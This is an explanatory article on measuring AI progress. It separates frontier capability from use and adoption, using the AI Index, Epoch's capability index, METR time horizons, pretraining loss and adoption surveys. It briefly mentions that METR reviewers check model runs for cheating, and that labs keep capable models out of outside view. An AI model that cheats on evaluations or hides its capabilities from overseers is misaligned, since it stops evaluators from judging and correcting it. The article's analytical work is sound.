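# Measuring AI Progress: Telling Growth in Use from Growth in Capability

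## How good AI is and how much it is used

Some statistics on AI progress, such as scores on a mathematics test, measure how good the best AI systems are. Others, such as the number of people who open a chatbot each week, measure how much people use, fund or study AI. Both kinds have risen for years, often together, and people call either one "progress". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, used both senses in his speech *I/O 2026* (2026). He called stories of how people use AI "the best measure of progress", and later praised a new model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, for outscoring the older Gemini 3.1 Pro on almost every test.

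Frontier capability is what the best existing AI system can do on stated tasks, under stated conditions and at a stated cost. The tasks must be stated because ability is uneven. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, notes that leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. Conditions matter because a model with a web browser and a calculator can do more than the same model without them. Cost matters because a developer can often get a better answer by paying for the model to work longer. A model counts from the day it works, regardless of who has access to it.

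Deployment volume is how much AI people and companies run, counted in users, requests, tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) or paid seats (the subscriptions an employer buys for its staff). Diffusion is the spread of that use through a population or an economy over time. *Diffusion of Innovation*, by the marketing scholar Anthony Di Benedetto, distinguishes adoption by individuals from diffusion, which it treats as the sum of those adoptions across a market. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures diffusion rather than volume, using anonymized data from Microsoft products to estimate the share of working-age people who use AI tools in each of 147 economies. Volume can grow without diffusion, as when a firm's programmers leave software agents running overnight, which adds many tokens but no new users.

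An input measure tracks what goes into making AI, such as money, computing power or researchers. One example is Google's capital spending, which was $31 billion in 2022 and which Pichai expected to be $180 to $190 billion in 2026. These figures don't show what the company will get for the money.

Differences between countries are the plainest evidence that capability and diffusion are separate quantities. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the rate is probably below 10%, according to Bengio and colleagues. Use varies this much even though the best model in the world is the same everywhere. Misra and colleagues found that the share of people who use AI rises strongly with a country's GDP, and that in poorer countries, people with internet access use AI at rates that suggest considerable unmet demand. Income and internet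 access account for much of the difference between countries.

### Training, inference, benchmarks and tokens

An AI model is a computer program that learns from examples. During training, developers feed it huge amounts of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjust its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal parts affect one another. The first and largest stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Later stages refine the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers. Inference is running the finished model to produce output in response to a request.

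Computing power for training therefore used to go with capability, and computing power for inference with use. This distinction is now less clear because developers build reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These systems do better on hard problems when they get more computing power during use, which Bengio and colleagues call inference-time scaling. Higher spending on inference can therefore reflect either more customers or more computation for the same customers.

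A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems or track them over the years. The benchmark record is the best published score. Research groups also combine many benchmarks into one scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI trends. Scores can mislead because the test questions may have been in a model's training data, which inflates its result, and because systems that do well under controlled testing often do worse in ordinary work. Still, benchmarks are at least designed to measure how good a system is.

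A token is the unit in which a language model processes and generates text. It can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough estimate of 75 English words per 100 tokens. The same passage can have different token counts depending on the model and language. Reasoning models also generate tokens that the user never sees but that OpenAI bills as output, so a one-line reply may have taken thousands of tokens. A token count measures how much text a model processed, not how useful that text was.

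### The split in the first AI Index

The AI Index, a project to collect data on the state of the field, drew this distinction before today's chatbots. A group led by the Stanford computer scientist Yoav Shoham published the project's first annual report in November 2017 (AI Index, 2017). The report sorted its main data under two headings, "Volume of Activity" for the "how much" aspects of the field and "Technical Performance" for the "how good" aspects. Shoham complained of "flying blind" without such data. Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* compared the index with gross domestic product and the S&P 500, but the group did not publish a single headline number.

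The first heading covered academic papers, course enrollment, conference attendance, startups and their funding, job openings, imports of industrial robots, the popularity of AI software among programmers, and the tone of press coverage. The second covered tests of how well machines label images, answer questions about pictures and documents, parse sentences, translate news, recognize speech, prove theorems, and solve large logic problems.

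The group had good reason to keep the headings apart, because the charts under them use units that can't be converted into one another. The yearly number of AI papers had grown more than ninefold since 1996. Since 2000, the number of active American AI startups had grown 14-fold, and annual venture capital for them had grown sixfold. The error rate of the best image-labeling systems fell from 28.5% in 2010 to below 2.5%. Nearly all the charts in both sets went "up and to the right", as the AI Index group wrote, which makes it easy to mistake them for a single trend even though they measure different things.

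In the 2017 data, hardly anything under "Volume of Activity" counted people using AI. The closest measures were robot imports and the stars that programmers give to software they like on the code-sharing site GitHub. The rest covered money, study and attention. Figures for weekly users, subscription revenue and monthly tokens became important only once there were general-purpose AI products. "How much" now covers both what goes into the field and what people do with its products, so input measures and deployment volume need separate names.

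The performance measures had problems too. Shoham's group warned that they might overstate technical progress, because they could track only areas with well-defined benchmarks. Five years before ChatGPT, the group listed dialogue among the areas that lacked one. For theorem proving, it measured the fraction of leading programs that could solve a given problem, averaged over many problems. This average did not describe the best system, and it could fall even as the field advanced, if someone introduced a program that solved novel problems but did badly on the old ones.

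Stanford kept both headings in *The 2018 AI Index Report* (2018). The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, still has a separate chapter on technical performance. It reports rising scores in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics, and tests that are becoming too easy for the models.

### Two imagined years

To tell whether an indicator measures AI capability or use, it helps to ask how it would change in a year when only one of the two changed. This helps more than sorting indicators by name.

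Suppose first that no lab trains a better model for a year, while use of the existing ones grows sevenfold. This is the constant-capability case. Growth on that scale is realistic. By Pichai's figures, Google's Gemini app went from 400 million monthly users to more than 900 million in the year to May 2026, and daily requests rose more than sevenfold, so the average user was making about three times as many requests as before. That was not a constant-capability year, because Google released better models, and Pichai gives them much of the credit for the growth. But use could grow as much with a fixed model, provided it was good enough that people who had not yet tried it would want it. Any indicator that rises in the constant-capability case does not measure capability alone.

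In the unreleased-model case, a lab trains a far better model and keeps it inside the company. An indicator that stays flat in the year this happens does not track frontier capability. A milder version has already occurred. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, describes how, in August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 to the public while holding back, for months, another model that had reached gold-medal level in the mathematics olympiad. Anyone who judged the frontier by what customers could buy that month would have placed it too low.

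| Indicator | Constant-capability case: no better model, sevenfold use | Unreleased-model case: far better model, no customers |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Rise, unless the same people just use AI more | Flat |
| Tokens | Rise | Flat for customers; the lab's internal count may rise |
| Revenue | Rises, unless prices fall as fast as use grows | Flat |
| Investment | Probably rises, to serve the demand | Probably rises, to pay for training |
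| Papers | May rise, as more people study AI in use | Hardly move |
| Benchmark records | Flat, if test conditions stay fixed | Rise only if someone publishes the scores |

Users and revenue behave as expected for measures of use, and so do tokens, except for those a lab consumes itself. That internal consumption can be large. By May 2026, Google's developers were running more than three trillion tokens a day through internal coding tools. This was only about 3% of the daily rate across Google's products, so even a surge in internal use might be hard to spot in the total.

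Investment probably rises whether AI's capability or its use is growing, so it is a poor guide to which kind of growth is happening. For example, Google designed one version of its latest chips for training and another for inference, but a single line for capital spending covers both.

Benchmark records do best of the indicators in the table, but they have two weaknesses. First, in the year when capability stays constant, a record can still rise slightly if testers give the old model more computing time or better tools, so careful testers report the conditions and cost along with the score. The second and harder problem arises in the year when a better model exists but hasn't been released. OpenAI announced its olympiad result, so the public record changed even though the product did not. If the company had said nothing, no public measure of performance would have changed. No indicator in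 the table reliably detects a model that its makers keep secret.

Some indicators are mixed, meaning that a change in either capability or use can move them. If a company switches its customers to a reasoning model, tokens per answer rise and answers usually improve, even if the number of customers stays the same. User counts also respond to capability, as well as to publicity. Misra and colleagues detected sharp increases in use after big product launches, such as the Chinese lab DeepSeek's in early 2025. Such a jump is evidence that something new came out, but only weak evidence of how much better it was, because people also flock to products that are cheap or in the news.

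### Two dates for a forecaster

Much of the interest in AI trends comes from people who want to estimate when something will happen. Their choice of data series matters because when AI will reach a capability milestone is a different question from when it will have a given economic effect.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe how gains in AI capability lead to wider use. Invention is the development of new methods that make AI more capable, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption and diffusion follow, and different factors limit the speed of each stage. They argue that the economic impact comes at the end of this process and takes decades to arrive. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model as an invention,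 a legal research tool that runs on it as an innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool en masse as diffusion.

In that example, a forecaster might ask when an AI system will answer legal research questions as accurately as an experienced lawyer, or when law firms will spend a fifth fewer hours on research. Test results help answer the first question, including results from systems that no firm has bought. The second requires data on firms and their working hours. A forecaster who dates the first event from law firms' subscriptions will probably put it too late, since the system may exist well before the firms sign up. Using test scores to date the second event will put it too early, by however long the firms then take to cut their research hours.

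The length of that lag is disputed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes two camps. Those who expect rapid diffusion point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but their main argument is that once AI can do part of the world's mental work, it can help people adopt AI, which will shorten the lag. Those who expect slow diffusion answer that regulators, liability rules, the need to reorganize firms and missing infrastructure will slow adoption however capable the models become. Organized opposition could add to the delay.

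The figures so far fit either view. Uptake has been very fast, but the review finds no effect yet on the economy as a whole. That could mean integration is slow, or it could be the early part of a productivity J-curve, in which firms spend time and money on reorganizing before the gains appear. The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence here than it seems. Anyone can open a free account in a minute without permission, whereas a hospital or a law firm has to change how its staff work, and account numbers are almost no help in estimating how long that takes. A forecaster who wants the second date has to estimate the lag separately, from cases where both the capability and its later effect were recorded.

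## Frontier capability and the indices that track it

A data series must meet four conditions to measure frontier capability. Each point must come from the best system that existed on that date, because an average over all models drops whenever a company releases a small, cheap one. The publisher must state the tasks. Scores from different years must share a scale, even though a test that was hard in 2023 may be trivial now. The record must also include the test conditions. According to Costa (2026), in an audit of the public evidence titled *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, these include the benchmark's version, the judge, the prompting method and the computing budget.

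A single benchmark usually can't place models from different periods on a shared scale. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would give both GPT and GPT-2 a score of zero, although GPT-2 was much better. On WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, the far stronger models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right. Epoch AI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, have each built a scale that covers a longer period. Since November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have also published a series from inside their own labs.

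### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) relies on different benchmarks having some models in common. Suppose models A and B took an easy test, and models B and C took a hard one. A and C have no test in common, but they can be compared through B's two scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes how to make all such comparisons at once. The paper uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

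Their method gives each model one number, its ability C, and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope a. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it 88%. The curve flattens near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% takes a bigger gain in ability than going from 50% to 55%. The slope is steeper when the questions are closer in difficulty, because models then go from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything within a narrow range of ability.

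A program then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues drop models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because those models have too few links to the rest. Many sets of numbers fit equally well. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves every prediction unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The researchers therefore fix WinoGrande at difficulty 0 and slope 1. Epoch's public index, the ECI, uses a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, differences between ECI scores are meaningful but ratios aren't, so a score of 160 doesn't make a model "7% better" than GPT-5.

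The fit uses no release dates and no data on computing power, yet the best models' abilities rise in a nearly straight line over time. That is some evidence that the index measures something real. The index also predicts individual scores fairly well, explaining about 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results.

The index gives each model only one number, so it can't show specialization. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while several of them did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. The benchmarks lean toward mathematics and reasoning, and splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight without adding any questions. The index also leaves out speed and price. It probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because almost every model still scores near zero on them and the fit has little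 other data to use.

### Fourteen points a year

The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. Since then the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The figures come from data that Epoch accessed on September 1, 2026, so they leave out the GPT-6 models. Some of the record-setting models were:

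| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed by definition |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The intervals are too wide to show which recent model is best. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score within 1.5 points of one another. The upward trend is much more certain, because the rise since GPT-4 is many times larger than the uncertainty in any of these scores.

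The slower line runs from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which appeared in February 2025 with a score of 137.6, when o1 had already reached 142.7. For its last five months, the line describes the best models of an older type, not the frontier. The comparison between 14 and 6 points therefore shows how fast two kinds of model improved. In an earlier analysis of the frontier as a whole, Epoch AI found a single break in April 2024, after which the record rose 90% faster.

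### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on experts' estimates. METR then gives an AI model some tools and a program that lets it work step by step, and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers check the runs for cheating.

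In the last step, METR plots the model's success against the logarithm of the time humans take on each task and fits an S-shaped curve, which falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter. The mathematics is close to Epoch's, except that METR uses human working time instead of an estimated difficulty. This gives the result a familiar unit, but METR needs a human time for every task, and those are slow to collect when a task takes days.

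GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, measured by how long tasks take human experts rather than how long the model can work on its own. Its results varied between tasks of about that length. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times are for capable people new to a project, who take longer than those who already know it. METR expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

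By 2026 the tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models reliably. In May, METR added a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model succeeds at almost everything, few data points show where its success rate falls to 50%, and small choices in the analysis start to matter. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing one mistake in its fitting method had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. METR estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, so a 20% cut amounts to about six weeks of progress.

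On November 20, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker where the work called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A time horizon in hours should therefore be reported with the kind of task it covers, since a model can be far ahead on code but behind on judgment.

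### Steady or exponential?

On the ECI, progress since late 2024 looks like a straight line. In hours of human work, it looks like an explosion. Both descriptions can be true of the same models. Ho and colleagues took the models that METR had measured and fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models and checking the line on the others. The match was close (an R² of 0.85), and the resulting formula is

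time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, which has an ability of 2.65 on the paper's scale, the formula gives a horizon of about 180 minutes, while METR measured 137. Because ability (C) is in the exponent, each one-unit increase multiplies the horizon by the same factor. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year at the time of the paper. If that rate holds, the horizon grows by a factor of 7.6 each year, doubling about every four months.

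Whether AI progress is accelerating depends on the unit of measurement. A time horizon that doubles every four months gains more hours each year than the year before, even though its doubling time is constant. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore took the logarithm of the horizon before checking for acceleration. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and scored each on later data. Progress had accelerated on the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. For all three, the best-scoring fit used one line for reasoning models and another for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast.

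A fourth series, which Epoch built from a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. That test allows five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that labs have not focused on in training. Epoch also had only about a year of data on it from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend. The three series that did speed up are mostly about programming and mathematics, which are easy to train on because software can check the answers. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a general acceleration than it appears.

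The choice of unit also affects whether the leading labs seem to be pulling away from everyone else. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending on computing power grows exponentially with one whose spending stays fixed. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, but the first gains computing power faster. On a bounded metric, such as a test scored from 0 to 100%, the gap between them always closes in the long run, because both end up near the maximum score. On an unbounded metric, the gap can last forever. The paper shows that, under mild conditions, it closes only if the metric grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. The ECI rises roughly in line with the logarithm of computing power, so a lead on it can last.

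Bounded and unbounded metrics can describe the same skill. Take a task made of many steps, where each step has the same independent chance of going wrong and one error ruins the result. Fogelson and colleagues give the formula, and a few values show how far the two measures diverge:

| Chance of error per step | Success on a 50-step task | Longest task with 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 69 steps |
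| 0.1% | 95% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | about 6,930 steps |

Going from the second row to the third adds less than 5 percentage points to the success rate but makes the feasible task ten times longer. An engineer who checks an AI's code every few hours will soon find the best model hardly better than a cheap one, while someone who wants to hand over the longest possible project will keep seeing a difference. Either scale can be right, depending on which of these people is asking. On bounded metrics, the gap narrows only in the long run. It widens first, and could keep widening for years.

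### Pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its loss on text it hasn't seen is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better, and the loss is the logarithm of another measure, perplexity. In November 2026 OpenAI published its own record of this loss, and its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a common measure of progress for AI developers.

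What customers do does not affect the loss. In the constant-capability case, the loss stays flat however much use grows. In the unreleased-model case, the lab sees it fall as soon as pretraining succeeds, but outsiders find out only if the lab publishes the result.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes the OpenAI data for METR. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested each model on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

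The main thing that loss leaves out is reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a lab rewards a model for good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic with the company's own loss curve and a list of drawbacks. The Japanese news site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives the figures that Anthropic used to compare loss with its own capability index, AECI:

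| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-highest ability. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The ECI rose by 27 points between those two models, so tracking only loss would have missed nearly all of that progress.

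In 2026 the mismatch went the other way, with loss breaking sharply from its trend while the ECI and the MCI (a newer METR measure) did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have suggested that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

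The break may have more ordinary causes. The LessWrong user gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep segment is mostly one company catching up, and extrapolating from it would be a mistake. Mowshowitz also mentions a possible measurement error, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its test sample is small. The catch-up explanation fits the timing well, but with only 13 data points, it is hard to distinguish from a real increase in the pace of research.

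Loss also can't be used to rank companies at the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure it on their own code, so an outsider can compare how fast the two curves fall but can't tell which lab is ahead.

### Broken links and shared sources

When a benchmark becomes too easy, its makers replace it, and old and new scores can't be joined into one series unless someone runs the same models on both versions. Costa checked how well such scores can be joined, using a sample of 62 AI systems with evidence up to August 12, 2026. Seven of them had results on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's task suite. On a logarithmic scale, the new results rose 1.206 times as steeply as the old ones (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). At that rate, a model with twice another's time horizon on the old version would have about 2.3 times the other's on the new one.

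Changing the task suite shortened METR's estimated doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131 days (METR, 2026). A chart that used the old suite (version 1.0) for early models and the new one (version 1.1) for later models would show some acceleration that came only from the switch. METR avoids this by measuring older models again on the new tasks.

The choice of scale matters for links too. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The differences between models were 1.3 times as large on MMLU-Pro in raw percentages, but almost the same on a logit scale, which accounts for the flattening near 0% and 100%. However, a comparison of six or seven models can reliably detect only distortions of about 25% or more, and Costa estimates that detecting one of 10% would take 23 to 31 models tested on both benchmarks.

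The ECI handles benchmark replacement better because it fits old and new benchmarks together, but its past scores change. In Epoch's earlier table, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 153.99 to 152.03. In the September data, GPT-5.2 leads by 153.31 to 153.06, presumably because more results have come in. Both models' score changes are within the margins of error, but a forecaster who wants to settle a bet on the ECI should save a dated copy of the scores.

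Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative findings in the sample (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon program. That share is not an estimate for the whole field. It partly reflects how Costa chose the sample, which began as an attempt to relate computing power to capability and needed measurements like METR's. Even so, 52 results from one set of tasks and one scoring process may all contain the same error, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it. Epoch's three accelerating series have the same problem to a lesser degree. One is METR's and the other two both use FrontierMath, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated measurements.

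### The public frontier and the best unreleased model

The ECI and the time horizon track the public frontier, meaning the best model whose results outsiders can see. An unreleased model can get onto the index if its scores are published. Epoch's earlier table includes PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, which Google and DeepMind described in papers in 2021 and 2022 and which Epoch lists as unreleased. A well-known model can also lack a score. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had to use outside estimates for Claude Mythos because Epoch had not published an official score.

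METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. Testing a model takes at least a week or two, and METR publishes the result only after the model is public. After its May 2026 update, the list still had no horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

A gap between training and release distorts the trend only if the length of the gap changes. If labs always waited four months, the public line would have the right slope but run four months late, which at 14 ECI points a year means about 5 points too low. If labs began to release models sooner, the public record would rise faster for a while with no change in the pace of research. If they held models back for longer, a real acceleration could look like a steady trend.

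Outsiders know little about the most capable models inside AI companies. OpenAI's loss chart includes one internal model, which Mowshowitz points out is a further step beyond GPT-6.2. METR plotted this model but left it out of its fit. In October 2026 METR also studied Anthropic with unusual internal access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

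Public scores up to August can't confirm or refute that. Between GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the ECI record rose by 18 points a year, clearly above trend. No model in Epoch's data beat Claude Fable 5 in the following two months, so the rate measured to mid-August is back to 14 points a year.

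## Users, adoption rates and revenue

Unlike the capability scales, user counts and revenue depend on how many people use a model, and each combines several kinds of growth. Adoption breadth is the share of people or firms that use AI, while use intensity is how much each of them uses it. If 20 of a company's 100 employees each send a chatbot five requests a day, the company sends 100 requests a day. A year later, that total could reach 200 because 40 employees send five requests each, which doubles breadth, or because the same 20 employees send ten each, which doubles intensity.

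Publishers sometimes confuse how many people use AI with how intensively they use it. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports a rise in "intensity of use", but its evidence is that in 26 economies more than 30% of working-age people now use AI, which is a measure of breadth.

Gallup's polls of American employees roughly measure both how many people use AI and how intensively they use it. In February 2026, 50% of employees used AI at work, up from 21% in mid-2023, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Only 13% used it daily, and 28% used it at least a few times a week. That last figure was 11% in 2023, according to the Gallup data in Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*. Frequent users therefore made up about 52% of all users in 2023 and 56% in 2026, so most of the growth in frequent use came from growth in the number of users.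 But frequency is a crude measure of intensity, because someone who asked a chatbot one question a day in 2023 and now runs coding agents all afternoon would count as a daily user in both years.

### The S-shaped curve

A new product usually spreads slowly at first, then quickly as people see others using it, then slowly again once most of those who want it have it. The standard formula for this is the logistic curve,

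share of users = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where t is time, L is the ceiling, k sets the speed and m is the date when the share reaches half the ceiling. It has the same shape as the test-score curves above, with time in place of ability.

Suppose a product never changes and the whole population could eventually adopt it. Its users make up 1% of the population in year 0 and 50% in year 4.

| Year | Share of population | Users compared with the year before |
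|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | |
| 1 | 3.1% | × 3.1 |
| 2 | 9.1% | × 3.0 |
| 3 | 24.1% | × 2.6 |
| 4 | 50% | × 2.1 |
| 5 | 75.9% | × 1.5 |
| 6 | 90.9% | × 1.2 |
| 7 | 96.9% | × 1.07 |
| 8 | 99% | × 1.02 |

The number of users grows fifty-fold in the first four years and only doubles in the next four. Someone who measured AI progress by user growth would conclude that AI advanced rapidly and then stagnated, although the product never changed.

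The ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. With the same speed and starting point but a ceiling of 50%, the share would be 3.0% after one year and 8.4% after two, almost the same as in the table. By year 4 it would be 33% instead of 50%. In mid-2025, Epoch AI fitted an S-curve to data from Ramp, a corporate credit card issuer, on the share of American businesses paying for AI. The share was approaching 40%, and the curve reached about 80% by 2028. Epoch called the fit naive, and the 80% depends heavily on the curve's ceiling.

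Epoch also compared ChatGPT with older technologies. The time a technology took to reach 70% of American households fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000. Extending such trends to 2022 gives about 8 years to reach 10% and 10.5 years to reach 30%. ChatGPT reached 10% of Americans as weekly users in just under two years, and 30% about six months later. It spread this fast partly because OpenAI could reach people through phones and computers they already owned, whereas electricity companies had to run a wire to every house.

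### Why adoption rates differ

Published adoption rates range from under 20% to almost 90%. The table lists the Gallup and Ramp figures alongside others from Microsoft, Stanford HAI and *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Stanford HAI also reports a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, and Allen's note draws on Census Bureau data.

| Publisher of the data | Population | What counts | Period | Rate |
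|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | People aged 15–64, worldwide | Use of a generative AI product, estimated from computer records | First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% |
| Microsoft | People aged 15–64, US | The same | First quarter of 2026 | 31.3% |
| Stanford HAI | Adults aged 18–64, US | Answering yes to a question about use | 2025 | 53% |
| Gallup | Employees, US | Use of AI at work | February 2026 | 50% |
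| Census Bureau | Firms, US | Adoption of AI by the firm | End of 2025 | About 18% |
| Ramp | Firms, US | Payment for AI products | Mid-2025 | Nearly 40% |
| McKinsey | Organizations, worldwide | Use in at least one business function | 2025 | 88% |

Geography accounts for much of the gap between 17.8% and 53%. Stanford HAI calls its 53% figure "population-level adoption", but it covers only Americans. The same chapter gives Microsoft's estimate for the United States in the second half of 2025 as 28.3%, which put the country 24th in the world despite its lead in building models. The large remaining gap between 28.3% and 53%, for the same country at about the same time, comes from differences in method.

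The 53% comes from an online survey of working-age Americans. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* counts employed people as users if they say they use generative AI either for their job or outside it. The questions don't specify a minimum frequency or a time period. In the third quarter of 2024, 44.6% of adults were users by this definition, but only 28.7% had used generative AI outside work in the previous week, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Use Last Week Outside of Work*. A year later, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reported an overall rate of 54.6%. Stanford's 53% combines all the year's survey rounds.

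Microsoft starts from anonymized records of which AI sites Windows users visit. Misra and colleagues multiply the share of those users who use AI by the share of the population with a computer, then add an estimate for phones. Suppose 40% of a country's Windows users use AI and 60% of its people have a computer. Then 24% of the population use AI on a computer. If phone use is half as common, another 12% use it on a phone. To avoid counting people twice, they subtract an estimated overlap of 24% × 12%, or about 3%, which leaves 33%. That overlap would be right if phone use and computer use were unrelated. If everyone who used AI on a phone also used it on a computer, the true figure would be 24%. Misra and colleagues accept that their method may slightly overestimate the total for this reason.

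They make two other adjustments that affect comparisons between countries. They leave out people with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity in a month, who may do most of their computing elsewhere. Where few people agree to share their data, as in parts of Europe, they blend the country's measured AI use with the world average. For example, if people in a country agree to share data at half the average rate, and its measured AI use is 40% when the world average is 15%, the published figure is 27.5%. Data are also thin for Russia, Iran and parts of China, and China has enough people that an error there could shift the world total.

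The survey is probably the better guide to how many Americans use AI at all, because Microsoft has to infer phone use from general web traffic. Microsoft's series is more useful for comparing countries, since it applies one method to all of them. Microsoft put the adoption rate among working-age people at 18.8% worldwide and 33.0% in the United States for the second quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

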